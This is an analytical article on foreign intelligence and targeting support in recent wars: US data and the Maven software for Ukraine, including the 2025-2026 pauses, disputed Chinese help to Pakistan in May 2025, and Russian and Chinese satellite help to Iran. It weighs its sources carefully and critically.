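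Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and that Maven's rate could fall below 30 per cent in snow. However, an officer using Maven could approve about 80 targets an hour, against 30 without it. Speed was the main attraction, because the software could search far more images than the analysts had time for, even though it missed things they would have seen. The models have probably improved since.

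Maven's marking of objects is documented, but its use to find targets for Ukraine is only reported. No public source shows what share of the target locations it found.

### "Points of interest"

American officials avoided the word "target" when they dealt with Ukraine. They called a Russian position on the ground a "point of interest" and a threat in the air a "track of interest". They hoped this wording would reduce the risk of Russian retaliation against NATO countries, and they insisted that they only shared information while Ukraine chose what to attack.

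The United States also limited what intelligence it shared. In the first weeks it withheld data that would help Ukraine retake the areas Russia had held since 2014. It refused to help with attacks on Russian territory, and the White House forbade sharing the whereabouts of the most senior Russian leaders, such as the chief of the armed forces. But the United States reportedly supplied the locations of mobile headquarters, and Ukrainian strikes on these killed Russian generals. American officials could truthfully say that they had not sent the location of any general, although they must have known that generals worked in these headquarters.

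Ukraine made decisions of its own. On a routine call in April 2022, American naval officers identified a ship in the Black Sea as the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's fleet there. The Ukrainians sank it soon afterwards. American officials had not known of the plan and were angry and alarmed, according to Jones, though they continued to share the positions of Russian ships. Ukraine also kept its wider plans from Washington until the summer of 2022, when it needed help with a counteroffensive.

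The *Moskva* incident fits the official description, since the Americans supplied a fact and the Ukrainians decided what to do with it. The Wiesbaden process fits it less well. A prioritized list of coordinates is advice on what to hit first, and Ukraine often could not check that advice because it did not know the source. In the later campaign against Crimea, American and British officers oversaw "virtually every aspect of each strike", including the missiles' flight paths. At that point the distinction between supplying information and deciding how to use it had little practical meaning, even if a Ukrainian gave the final order. A European intelligence chief who learned how closely NATO officers were involved said, "They are part of the kill chain now."

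Russian President Vladimir Putin made a similar argument in September 2024. He said Ukraine could not use Western long-range missiles without Western satellite data and NATO personnel to program the flights, so using them to strike Russia would mean NATO was at war. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and he exaggerated if he meant all of Ukraine's long-range weapons, because Ukraine's own drones had reached Russian air bases as early as December 2022.

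### Which limits moved, and how Russia reacted

Washington relaxed its rules step by step. The table lists the main changes alongside Russian threats and actions from about the same time, though the changes and the Russian moves sometimes had different causes.

| Date | What Washington newly allowed | Russian threats | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Targeting data for attacks in the occupied Donbas and Crimea | Nuclear threats in April and May | Continued its conventional offensive in the east |
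| October 2022 | Positions of ships beyond Crimea's waters; CIA help with drone attacks on the port of Sevastopol | A Russian general discussed using a tactical nuclear weapon | Left a grain export deal for four days; retreated across the Dnieper |
| May 2024 | American weapons against targets in Russia near Kharkiv | Putin spoke of arming the West's enemies | Signed a defence treaty with North Korea, whose troops later fought Ukraine |
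| September 2024 | CIA help with a drone attack on a munitions depot at Toropets, 290 miles from the border | Putin announced a looser nuclear doctrine | No open attack on a NATO state |
| November 2024 | American long-range missiles against targets deeper in Russia | Putin signed the new doctrine | Fired an Oreshnik, a nuclear-capable missile, at Ukraine |

Some of these threats had little to do with intelligence. Jones links the nuclear threats of spring 2022 to American diplomacy, including a remark by the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, that he wanted to see Russia weakened. The most alarming moment came in October 2022, when the United States intercepted a message from the Russian commander in Ukraine, General Sergei Surovikin. He indicated that Russia might have to use a tactical nuclear weapon to stop the Ukrainians from crossing the Dnieper and advancing on Crimea. American analysts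 had put the chance of this at 5 to 10 per cent and feared that it would rise to 50 per cent if the Russian defence collapsed, but the Ukrainians stopped at the river.

Before the Oreshnik launch of 21 November 2024, Russia notified Washington through the channels that the two countries use to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *‘We will adapt’ — Ukraine’s soldiers say after US intel cut*. Russia was evidently trying to frighten Ukraine's supporters without letting them mistake the launch for a nuclear attack.

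In May 2024 Ukraine attacked radar stations that Russia uses to detect incoming nuclear missiles. This resembles the hypothetical case of Norland and Sudmark, except that the United States, though worried, kept sharing intelligence. It also kept sharing intelligence when Ukraine attacked Russian oil refineries.

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon or openly attack a NATO country after any of these steps. This is fairly strong evidence that Russia threatened more than it would do in response to a small change, but much weaker evidence about larger changes, because the Biden administration generally moved only when it judged the risk acceptable. Russia may also have retaliated in less visible ways. Jones describes arson and bomb plots against American and European facilities, and in 2026 Russia reportedly helped Iran with targeting against American forces.

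As the rules changed, Ukraine struck further into Crimea and then into Russia. Jones concludes that the United States "abetted" this escalation despite its controls on how Ukraine used the intelligence. It is hard to say how much of this expansion depended on American help, because Ukraine was improving its own drones at the same time.

### The six-day pause of March 2025

On 28 February 2025 Zelensky and President Donald Trump quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House. Washington froze military aid a few days later and stopped sharing intelligence on 5 March. Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, said the Ukrainians had "brought this on themselves" by not cooperating in peace talks. The satellite company Maxar reportedly restricted Ukraine's access to its images. The United States resumed sharing intelligence on 11 March, after Ukrainian negotiators in Saudi Arabia accepted a 30-day ceasefire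 that Russia did not agree to.

Accounts differ on what intelligence the United States stopped sharing. In Defense One's *Even a brief pause in the flow of US arms and intel*, a source with knowledge of the decision said the pause covered only intelligence collected over Russian territory. The same article cites Oliver Carroll of The Economist, who reported that the Americans first stopped sending targeting data for HIMARS and then, at 2 p.m. Kyiv time, cut a link that carried alerts. Ukraine was also not receiving real-time information for long-range strikes on occupied territory, which does not fit the first account.

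Soldiers and commanders along the front told the Kyiv Independent that they noticed little or no difference. Their own drones showed them Russian positions, and Ukraine's own Delta software puts such information on a shared map. "My drones give me the intelligence," said an artilleryman fighting in Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied since August 2024. Mykhailo Samus, a Ukrainian military analyst, said Ukraine could replace American intelligence and had its own satellite images for planning strikes in Russia.

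Euromaidan Press' *US rebuilt full intelligence sharing with Ukraine* quotes a Ukrainian officer who said that the pause in US intelligence sharing had left "hundreds of dead Ukrainians". It also reports that the pause let Russian troops retake ground in Kursk and put thousands of Ukrainians at risk of encirclement.

Zelensky said in February 2025 that about 46,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died in the war, an average of 42 a day, or about 250 every six days. Hundreds of additional deaths would therefore have roughly doubled the toll over six days. That seems too high for the whole front, but it is conceivable if the officer also counted deaths after the pause, or if the true average was higher than the official one. The officer gave no method for separating deaths caused by the pause from others.

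If the pause in American intelligence affected the fighting, it most plausibly did so in Kursk. The Ukrainians there were on enemy territory, at the end of a long and exposed supply road, and the Russians advanced quickly during the pause. But on 8 March Russian soldiers came through a disused gas pipeline to attack the town of Sudzha, an operation that must have taken longer to prepare than the three days since the pause began. The Russian offensive was already under way, so the loss of intelligence probably made the Ukrainian retreat more dangerous rather than causing it.

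The soldiers and the officer could both be right, since a drone crew sees the nearest few kilometres itself, while a general planning a retreat needs to know what is moving 50 or 100 kilometres away. Viktor Kevliuk, a retired Ukrainian officer, told the Kyiv Independent that air defence crews normally keep their long-range radars off so that the Russians cannot find them, and turn them on when satellites warn of a launch. Without the warning, crews must either keep the radars on, at greater risk of being found, or react late.

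The six-day pause is a poor test of Ukraine's dependence over a longer period. Information about fixed targets stayed useful, and commanders could postpone operations until the feed came back. The simultaneous freeze on weapons also makes it difficult to isolate the effect of losing the intelligence, although shells already in Ukraine did not run out in that time. In the Belfer Center's *U.S.-Ukraine Intelligence Sharing*, Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence at Harvard, called a lasting cut-off potentially "catastrophic", partly because American missile systems need American data, which other countries' data cannot simply replace. He also doubted that Europe could fill the gap. The United States reportedly provides 75 to 80 per cent of the intelligence in the Five Eyes, its partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

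The pause worked better as pressure. Ukraine accepted a ceasefire proposal within a week, and Walton regards the pause as a key reason, though the weapons freeze also pressed Ukraine to accept.

### New threats and another interruption

Reuters reported on 21 November 2025 that American officials had threatened to cut off intelligence and weapons if Ukraine did not agree within days to the framework of a 28-point peace plan. The plan would have required Ukraine to give up land it still held in the Donbas and to limit the size of its army. The threat helped bring Ukraine to talks in Geneva, where it negotiated changes instead of accepting the original text. Washington did not carry out the threat and kept supplying intelligence.

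George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says that in 2025 the Trump administration allowed intelligence to be shared with Ukraine for attacks on Russian energy facilities, and that the attacks then became much more effective (Babel, a Ukrainian news site). In August 2026 Politico reported that intelligence sharing had returned to its level before the pause. 24 Канал's *США передають Україні розвіддані для ударів по Росії* (2026), summarising an article in The Atlantic, adds that Washington was still providing the data free and that the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, had helped preserve the arrangement.

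Two months later, the United States reportedly threatened another cut. The Washington Post reported on 14 October that the United States had warned Ukraine it would immediately end all intelligence sharing if strikes on refineries continued, according to the New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. threatens to halt intelligence sharing if Ukraine continues striking Russian refineries* (2026). The United States had earlier helped Ukraine choose or reach some targets of this kind.

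By then Ukraine was complaining of missing data. Zelensky said no warning had come before Russia launched five ballistic missiles and more than 100 drones, while Trump said sharing continued (Murdoch, 2026, *US continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Trump says amid Russia deal backlash*). On 18 October, Zelensky said the Americans had interrupted the flow but had since "de-blocked" it (Reuters, 2026, *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*). His office said the interruption lasted three days (h.ua, 2026, *Зеленський заявив, що США відновили обмін розвідданими з Україною*).

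The dispute was possible because a warning service is normally silent. A country that receives no alerts cannot immediately tell whether the supplier has stopped sending them, a satellite has missed a launch or nobody has fired, whereas a customer who loses a cloud account sees an error message. Washington could deny the interruption, which became apparent only when Russian missiles arrived without warning.

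The episode also weakens part of Samus's claim. A year and a half after the first pause had given Europe and Ukraine a strong reason to find a substitute, Zelensky said that Ukraine still got information on Russian ballistic launches only from the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine seconds after launch, and few countries have them. A ballistic missile can reach a Ukrainian city within minutes, so residents depend heavily on American launch warnings even if soldiers at the front can manage without U.S. help.

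SpaceX was also involved in the October dispute. Ukraine's defence ministry said that the company had restricted its Starshield terminals without warning. Starshield is the military version of the Starlink satellite internet service. Civilian Starlink terminals still worked. Zelensky believed that SpaceX was responding to a message from the American government. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said only that Starshield was unavailable to Ukraine and that the matter was under discussion. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government or the company made the decision, unlike when Microsoft publicly closed some of the Israeli army's accounts.

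### Palantir, the Brave1 Dataroom and Ukraine's leverage

Palantir, which builds Maven for the Pentagon, also works directly with Ukraine. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, met Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022, and Ukrainian agencies have since used its software to combine satellite images, drone video and ground reports. Karp said in early 2023 that his company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". This claim is unsupported and hard to reconcile with soldiers' use of their own drones and Delta to find targets.

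In January 2026 Ukraine opened the Brave1 Dataroom, built with Palantir. Brave1 is the government's programme for supporting defence technology companies. The Dataroom lets approved developers train AI models on recordings from the war, at first mainly ordinary and thermal images of Russian attack drones in flight. In March the government opened its combat data to allies too. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the data included millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, and that partners could train models without direct access to sensitive databases.

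Such data is valuable because vision models often fail in conditions missing from their training data, as Maven did in snow. Staged pictures from a training ground rarely show a drone through smoke, at night and over a jammed video link. The number of images alone is a poor measure of a dataset's value, as with the training footage for Hanwha's missile, but images from thousands of separate flights would cover many more situations. Ukraine has documented the Dataroom's existence and purpose, but no public test results show how much training there improves a model.

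Ukraine was supplying the United States with information long before this. After 2014, the head of its military intelligence gave the CIA top-secret Russian military documents, and the CIA built 12 secret bases near the Russian border, where Ukrainians intercepted communications and relayed them to American analysts. Jones shows that this intelligence gave Ukraine some protection. In 2016, Ukraine sent commandos to plant explosives at a Russian base in Crimea, despite an American ban on helping with such operations. The mission failed and Putin threatened retaliation. Vice President Joe Biden warned Ukraine that another raid would end American support, and some of President Barack Obama's advisers wanted to end it immediately, but the CIA persuaded Obama to continue.

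The United States also benefits from supporting Ukraine and would lose those benefits if it dropped the country. In August 2026 John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, said that Ukrainian intelligence on Russia was valuable to Washington. Ukraine's combat data is also valuable, because American companies and the Pentagon need realistic material to train their models.

Washington can hurt Ukraine faster than Ukraine can hurt Washington, however. If Washington stops missile warnings, Ukrainians may die the same night. If Ukraine closes the Dataroom, models already trained there will still work, and their accuracy will decline only over months, as Russia changes its drones and tactics. Ukraine also built the Dataroom with an American company, which Washington could order to stop work. Ukraine's data makes the country a more useful partner in the long run, but the data did not prevent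 the interruption of October 2026, nine months after the Dataroom opened.

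## Chinese help to Pakistan in the May 2025 clash with India

Indian officers say that China gave Pakistan current information on Indian positions during four days of fighting in May 2025. Pakistan denies it, and the general who was then India's chief of defence staff has since called the claim speculation. The existence of a live Chinese feed is therefore in dispute, whereas nobody doubts that Washington sends Ukraine intelligence, and the arguments there concern how much and when it stopped.

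### The four days

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on 7 May India struck nine sites it linked to terrorist groups, in what it called Operation Sindoor, and Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. For two nights the countries sent drones at each other while their armies exchanged fire in Kashmir. On 10 May India hit Pakistani air bases, Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles, and both accepted a ceasefire. Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) puts the death toll at fewer than 200. One nuclear state had used air power on another's territory only once before, in a much smaller clash between India and Pakistan in 2019.

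### One network, mostly from one supplier

Pakistan fought with Chinese J-10C fighters, PL-15 air-to-air missiles and HQ-9 air defence batteries, the first use of such modern Chinese weapons in a conflict of this kind. India's deputy army chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, said 81 per cent of the military hardware Pakistan had acquired in the previous five years was Chinese, according to Scroll's *China shared live inputs with Pakistan during Operation Sindoor*.

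Sensors, aircraft and missiles are more effective when they share data. A fighter that switches on its radar can reveal itself, because enemy receivers pick up the beam. The Reuters article *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025) describes how Pakistan avoided this. A surveillance plane well behind the border scanned the sky with its radar and sent the picture over a data link to the J-10s, which could fly closer with their own radars off.

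Pakistani officials say that the PL-15 that hit a French-made Rafale was fired from about 200 km away. If it averaged one kilometre a second, it flew for more than three minutes, long enough for a fighter moving at 250 metres a second to cover 50 km. The missile therefore needs course corrections until it is close enough to find the target with its own radar. Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *Key Questions about the India-Pakistan Aerial Clashes*, asks whether the surveillance plane sent these corrections instead of the fighter that fired the missile. If so, Indian pilots would have had much less warning.

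An integrated combat network is easier to build with equipment from one supplier, because its products tend to share message formats and the buyer doesn't have to persuade, for example, a French company to open its software to a Russian one. Pervaiz, in *China's Role in the May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, credits an integrated Chinese combat network and contrasts it with India's Russian air defences, French fighters and Israeli drones. Indian officials told Shah and Patel that their variety of suppliers was slowing India's attempt to build such a network.

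The network Pakistan used was only partly Chinese. The surveillance plane was Swedish, and two Pakistani officials said that Data Link 17, which connected it to the Chinese equipment, was Pakistan's own. In July 2025 the head of China's air force visited Pakistan to discuss how it had put the system together, which suggests that Chinese officers had not been running it. The Chinese equipment also performed unevenly. Officials on both sides acknowledge that India's BrahMos cruise missiles repeatedly got through Pakistan's air defences.

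### Whether China sent live intelligence

Ashok Kumar, who directs a research group under India's defence ministry, said in May 2025 that China had helped Pakistan rearrange its radars and air defences and adjust its satellite coverage of India in the 15 days between the Pahalgam killings and the first strikes (The Japan Times). Singh went further on 4 July, saying Pakistan had received "live inputs" during the conflict itself. India had earlier said it saw no sign of actual Chinese help, according to Arab News' *China helped Pakistan with ‘live inputs’ in conflict with India* (2025).

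Singh's evidence was a remark by Pakistani officers in talks between the two armies. They said they knew a particular Indian weapon was "primed" and asked India to pull it back. That shows at most that Pakistan knew about the weapon. It could have learned this from China, a spy, an intercepted message or its own sensors, and Singh did not explain how he ruled out the other three. The remark also concerns a weapon waiting to fire, so it would not show that China had helped to shoot anything down.

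General Anil Chauhan, who was chief of defence staff during the clash, said in a lecture in August 2026, after leaving the post, that India had no way of knowing whether China had passed targeting data to Pakistan over secure links. He distinguished this from servicing equipment and selling satellite images. He argued that images prove little because anyone can buy them from American or Chinese companies. Pakistan had noticed when India moved BrahMos launchers, but Chauhan could not tell whether it learned this from satellites or human informants. He also noted that Pakistani briefings had placed an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its true position, which would be odd if Pakistan had a good live feed from Chinese satellites (The Wire).

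Both officers had reasons to take the positions they did. Singh was calling for better air defences at a defence industry event. Chauhan spoke less than a month before a summit in India that China's president was expected to attend, while the two governments were trying to repair relations. However, Chauhan had made the same point about commercial images in 2025, so the summit can't be the whole explanation. His argument also overlooks that a purchased image can be a form of state support if the seller answers to the state. The same problem arises with Chinese satellite firms and Iran.

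Bronk is the most cautious of those who think that China helped. He is fairly confident that China passed on something, but much less sure that it mattered in the air battle. He lists Chinese intelligence and command support among what analysts can already state, and writes that Chinese assistance as a whole let Pakistan perform "significantly better" than India had anticipated. He bases this on wreckage and on conversations with officials in many countries, and calls the data fragmentary. Later in the article, he leaves open how important Chinese satellites were.

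Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, called claims of external support "irresponsible and factually incorrect" (Asia News Network's *Pakistan army chief dismisses 'factually incorrect' claims of external input* (2025)). In May 2026, however, Chinese state television interviewed Zhang Heng, an engineer from the institute that develops China's fighters, who said he had given technical support on site in Pakistan during the fighting, as Choi and Zhang report in *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India*. The teams' task was to ensure that the aircraft "performed at full combat potential" (The Pioneer's *China admits backing Pakistan during conflict with India*). Chauhan thought this unremarkable, since Russian, French and Israeli technicians do the same for India under contract. It is still external support, so Munir's blanket denial is weak evidence against other claims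 of Chinese help.

China's foreign ministry has been vaguer, describing military cooperation with Pakistan as normal and not aimed at any third party. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, wrote in November 2026 that Indian officials had asserted that Pakistan "may have received" real-time imagery or other intelligence, and that China had "neither confirmed nor overtly denied" it. The passage, quoted in IANS's *US report flags China's military assistance to Pakistan during Operation Sindoor* (2026), adds no evidence of the commission's own. At a commission hearing that February, the analyst Sameer Lalwani had said that Pakistan was "effectively" getting "live inputs" (South Asian Herald (2026)). "Live inputs" is Singh's phrase, so the testimony looks more like a repetition of his claim than a second source.

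The newest material comes from Digantara, an Indian company that tracks objects in orbit. Sam (2026) reports in *Pahalgam Terror Attack* that the company examined 1,332 Chinese space objects and found 37 manoeuvres between 15 and 30 April 2025 that increased coverage of Pahalgam and other places in Jammu and Kashmir. Two satellites changed orbit within hours of the killings, which fits part of Kumar's account, but another had done so on 16 April, six days before the killings. The significance of the total depends on how many such manoeuvres China makes in an ordinary fortnight.

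Digantara also identified three Chinese satellites watching the Gujarat coast, one of them from a series designed to pick up radar and radio emissions (Business Today's *3 Chinese satellites kept watch on Gujarat coast during Operation Sindoor* (2026)). Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, dates those passes to 10 and 11 May, when the fighting was ending. Most of it had taken place elsewhere. Orbital data can show where a satellite could look, but not whether China shared what it collected with Pakistan, and China has ample reason of its own to watch Indian forces.

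Pakistan is also gaining satellites of its own. China has launched five for it since January 2025, including one in an orbit that favours South Asia, according to Business Standard's *Why China's space link with Pakistan matters to India* (2026). As that fleet grows, it will become harder to tell whether China supplied an image or Pakistan took it with its own satellite.

### No sign that AI chose the targets

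In the most detailed public account of the air battle, Air Chief Marshal Zaheer Sidhu chose the targets, telling his staff to go after the Rafales. "He wanted Rafales," a senior officer who was there told Shah and Patel. Shaikh (2026), a Pakistani critic of the American commission, objects that nobody can credit a state's battlefield strategy to its arms supplier, and the evidence supports her on this point.

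Data Link 17 carries radar tracks between machines, which requires no machine learning. Air forces can also identify a Rafale without it, by comparing the signals the aircraft emits with a library of known ones. Machine learning might have helped Chinese analysts find launchers in satellite images, or Pakistani software rank targets, but both ideas are conjecture and fall below even the "reported" grade, because no insider who has spoken has described either.

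The only use of AI in the conflict that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributed to China was propaganda. Its 2025 report described fake accounts that spread AI-generated pictures of wreckage from Indian jets to hurt sales of the Rafale (Northeast Herald's *US report says China masterminded 'disinformation campaign' on Rafale after Operation Sindoor*). The commission's *Errata to 2025 Annual Report* (2025) later corrected errors in a summary of that campaign, including about aspects of China's involvement.

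India used some of the most autonomous weapons in the clash, reportedly Israeli Harpy and Harop munitions. Chauhan said that one of them, searching for radars around the Sargodha air base, probably ran out of time after about two hours and came down about 10 km away on Kirana Hills, an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. He denied that India had aimed at the hills and warned that such a mistake could send an unintended nuclear signal. A weapon without AI can create the same danger by landing in the wrong place.

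### How surprise affected India's losses and next steps

Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets. The Stimson Center paper finds evidence for up to four, and Bronk counts a Rafale, a MiG-29 and probably a Sukhoi. Two Indian officials told Shah and Patel that the main cause of the losses was a wrong estimate of the PL-15 missile's range. The Rafale pilots believed it could reach only about 150 km, the widely cited range of the export version, and thought they were safe.

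Hidden Chinese help did matter, if that includes supplying a missile with a longer range than advertised. The missile itself was no secret, as Pakistan had shown it on a fighter shortly before the clash. A secret satellite feed might have added to the surprise, but India's misjudgement of the range, the data link and India's own orders explain much of the losses without one. India's defence attaché in Jakarta said that it lost aircraft only because political leaders had forbidden attacks on Pakistan's military sites and air defences. Pakistan had also brought down at least one Indian aircraft in 2019, before it bought the J-10.

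If India had known the missile's true range, it might have launched its weapons from farther away, or opened with a much larger attack to destroy Pakistan's air defences first. Models of war as failed bargaining treat hidden strength as a cause of fighting, but here it may also have kept India's first attack small.

After the losses, Chauhan said, India "rectified tactics". It went from striking buildings linked to militants to striking radars on 8 and 9 May, and then at least nine air bases and radar sites on 10 May. One would expect this order if the losses had pushed India to escalate. Clary notes that hitting radars served the air force's interest in making the sky safer for its pilots, especially if it had just lost aircraft.

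Pakistan's public denial of a drone attack also contributed to the escalation. India presented its radar strikes as a response to that attack, which it said Pakistan had made on 15 places the night before. Because Pakistan denied it, many Pakistanis saw India's strikes as fresh aggression. By the next day Pakistan had aimed at 36 locations, according to NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*. Clary thinks the fighting could have ended on 7 May, since India had struck its targets and Pakistan had shown that it could inflict losses in return, but Pakistan's leaders apparently judged their success in the air too small to deter India. If so, the Chinese equipment increased India's losses in its first strike but did not give Pakistan enough confidence to stop.

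### Why the fighting stopped

The early losses may instead have kept the conflict small. India then relied on missiles and drones fired from a distance, and no crewed aircraft seems to have entered the other side's airspace, which spared both governments a captured pilot. But both air forces had already stayed on their own side on 7 May, before either had lost a plane, so fear of air defences must have influenced them from the start.

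A better argument that Chinese weapons helped to end the clash is that they gave Pakistan, the weaker side, a success to point to. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, holds that India and Pakistan back down when each trusts the other not to force it into a humiliating defeat or a nuclear escalation. By 10 May Pakistan could celebrate shooting down Indian jets, India could celebrate damaging Pakistani air bases, and both declared victory. If Pakistan had lost on 7 May as well as on 10 May, its army would have found the ceasefire much harder to accept.

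American pressure probably did more. On 9 May Vice President Vance called Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi about what officials described as a high probability of dramatic escalation. CNN reported that "alarming intelligence" received before the heaviest strikes prompted the call, but nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. American officials talked to both sides before the ceasefire. China also urged restraint, while its foreign minister backed Pakistan's "legitimate security concerns" (GMF's *China's Role in the India-Pakistan Clash*). India and Pakistan made fewer overt nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises, although fear of nuclear war was behind much of the caution.

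China also took a risk, because its engineers were working at a Pakistani air base while India was attacking air bases. If an Indian missile had killed them, Beijing would have had to decide whether to retaliate. A maintenance contract can therefore draw a supplier into a client's war even without a treaty.

Hidden Chinese help to Pakistan is unlikely to surprise India again. *'IAF Takes China, Pakistan Threats Seriously'* (Bhattacharjya, 2026) quotes an Indian Air Force representative as saying that the assistance Pakistan receives is now "a factor in our planning". Indian commanders who assume that China is feeding Pakistan data, whether or not it is, have good reason to hit radars, surveillance planes and data links on the first night of a future clash. India's political leaders ruled out such first-night strikes in 2025.

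## Russian and Chinese targeting help to Iran

The Indian officers who accused China of helping Pakistan did not name a satellite or a company, but American officials have named companies. On 17 April 2025 Tammy Bruce, a State Department spokeswoman, said that Chang Guang Satellite Technology was "directly supporting" attacks on American interests by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that holds Yemen's capital and had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. Watkins reports in *Chinese company supplying Houthis with satellite imagery for attacks, US says* that the Houthis were using the company's images in their attacks. Bruce added that Beijing had continued to support the company after Washington raised the matter in private. Her statement, as Watkins reports it, contained nothing an outsider could check.

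Chang Guang runs Jilin-1, China's largest constellation of Earth-imaging satellites, which has more than 150 of them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institute, backed the company's founding. Chinese state media say the satellites can revisit any place up to 40 times a day. The company has denied helping the Houthis or Russian fighters in Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. The United States sanctioned it in 2023 for allegedly supplying images to Wagner, a Russian private army.

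Similar accusations returned on a larger scale after 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at American bases and the Gulf states that host them. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April but were fighting again by July.

### What Russia reportedly supplied

Within a week of the first strikes, three officials familiar with American intelligence said that Russia was passing Iran the locations of American warships and aircraft, according to The Washington Post and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Russia is providing Iran intelligence to target U.S. forces, officials say*. Sources told CNN that much of the intelligence consisted of satellite images, Bertrand, Sciutto and colleagues reported in *Russia is aiding Iran’s war effort by providing intel*. Iran needed the images because it has only a handful of military-grade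 satellites, and the officials said that American and Israeli strikes had already weakened its own ability to find American forces.

Dara Massicot, an expert on the Russian military at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed to Iran's precise hits on early-warning radars as a sign of outside help. But these large radars stay in one place for years, so Iran could have known their positions long before the war. Hits on aircraft and mobile air defences are better evidence, because these targets move.

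*Russia continues to aid Iran in war with US, Ukraine says* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Russia at first sent Iran limited intelligence drawn from satellite images and later sent the images themselves. A supplier that sends only its conclusions can control what its client learns and hide how good its cameras are. With the images, Iran's analysts can measure coordinates themselves and look for things the Russians never mentioned. American officers in Wiesbaden gave Ukraine coordinates without revealing how they found them, so Russia seems to have given up more control than the United States did.

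The most detailed list of Russian satellite surveys comes from a Ukrainian intelligence assessment, which Balmforth and Irish describe in *Russia supplies Iran with cyber support, spy imagery to hone attacks*. It includes at least 24 surveys of the Middle East between 21 and 31 March, covering 46 sites in 11 countries. Five covered King Khalid Military City in Saudi Arabia, apparently to find parts of THAAD, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Iran attacked military bases and headquarters within days of the surveys. Russia and Iran organised the exchange through a permanent communications channel, and Russian military spies in Tehran may have helped.

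A Western military source and a regional security source told Reuters that their own intelligence showed Russia sharing images with Iran. This supports Ukraine's claim, which would be weak evidence alone because Ukraine gains if Americans see Russia as a participant in a war against them. Kayhan Space, an American company that tracks satellites, found that Russian satellites may have passed over the Gulf more often than Ukraine had counted, but cautioned that a satellite does not necessarily photograph the places it passes over.

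*Russia's Wartime Support for Iran* (Joja, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, has confirmed that Russia aided Iran during the war. This is the firmest public statement of Russian help, because Caine spoke on the record and had access to American intelligence. Joja also writes that Russian intelligence gave Iran a list of 55 critical energy sites in Israel, which resembles the prioritised target lists that American analysts drew up for Ukraine.

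The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, declined to comment in March, and the Russian defence ministry did not respond to Reuters. The sharing is unsurprising, since a treaty that Russia and Iran signed in January 2025 commits their intelligence services to exchange information "to strengthen national security and counter common threats".

### Several satellites over one air base

On 27 March 2026 Iran hit Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, wounding at least 12 Americans and wrecking an E-3 Sentry, a plane that carries a large radar and directs other aircraft. Investigators have studied this strike more closely than any other, but they disagree about which satellites helped Iran target the base.

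According to the Ukrainian assessment, a Russian satellite photographed the base days before the attack and passed over again on 28 March to see the damage. The regional security source confirmed this to Reuters. In early March CNN wrote that nobody could clearly link any single Iranian attack to Russian intelligence. In September it made that link for the attack on Prince Sultan, citing two American officials and orbital data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East*. OAF Nation's *Russian Satellites Linked to Iran Attacks* adds that CNN counted 14 Russian intelligence satellites passing over the base shortly before the strike.

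However, the Financial Times had found in leaked Iranian military documents that Iran's Revolutionary Guards acquired a Chinese satellite, TEE-01B, after its launch in 2024 and used it to watch American bases, according to RedState's *New Report* (2026). The Guards had pictures of Prince Sultan that the satellite took three days before the strike, according to razomua.media's *Chinese Satellite Over American Bases*.

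Both accounts can be true, since an army planning a raid uses every picture it can get. But CNN also reasoned that such precision would have been impossible without Russian satellites, which is hard to accept if the Guards had recent pictures of their own. The leaked documents also concern what Iran possessed, while the orbital data show only what Russia could see. Russia's satellites may still have added something, because some of them detect radio signals or use radar, which works at night and through cloud, and because a picture taken three days earlier cannot show a plane that has landed since.

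Officials and journalists have tied this strike to Russian data, but nobody has published the image or message that Russia sent. It is also unclear whether Iran would have missed the radar plane without that data.

### What orbital data can prove

In the largest study of this kind, the Geneva company AURORAH Geosignal Intelligence tracked 72 Russian military and government satellites and compared their movements with 40 missile and drone attacks on Saudi Arabia by the Houthis and Iraqi militias between July and October 2026. It found that Russian satellites had been over the target area before and after every attack, which its founder, Nawaf Obaid, described to the Associated Press as "a 100% match" (The Moscow Times, *Russian Spy Satellites Helping Iran's Allies Target Sites in Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

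That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A typical reconnaissance satellite circles the Earth about 15 times a day, and if it can look 500 km to either side, it can view Riyadh on most days. With 72 such satellites there would be dozens of passes a day, so a search would find one before and after each attack even if Russia had sent nothing. A better test would compare the days before attacks with ordinary days. AURORAH came closer to this when it reported more reconnaissance around especially sensitive targets in September.

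Obaid also cites an attack on King Fahd Air Base that hit an Italian fighter and left a Saudi aircraft nearby undamaged. The attack may have been aimed at the Italian jet, but a single drone that lands among parked aircraft will often hit one and miss the next.

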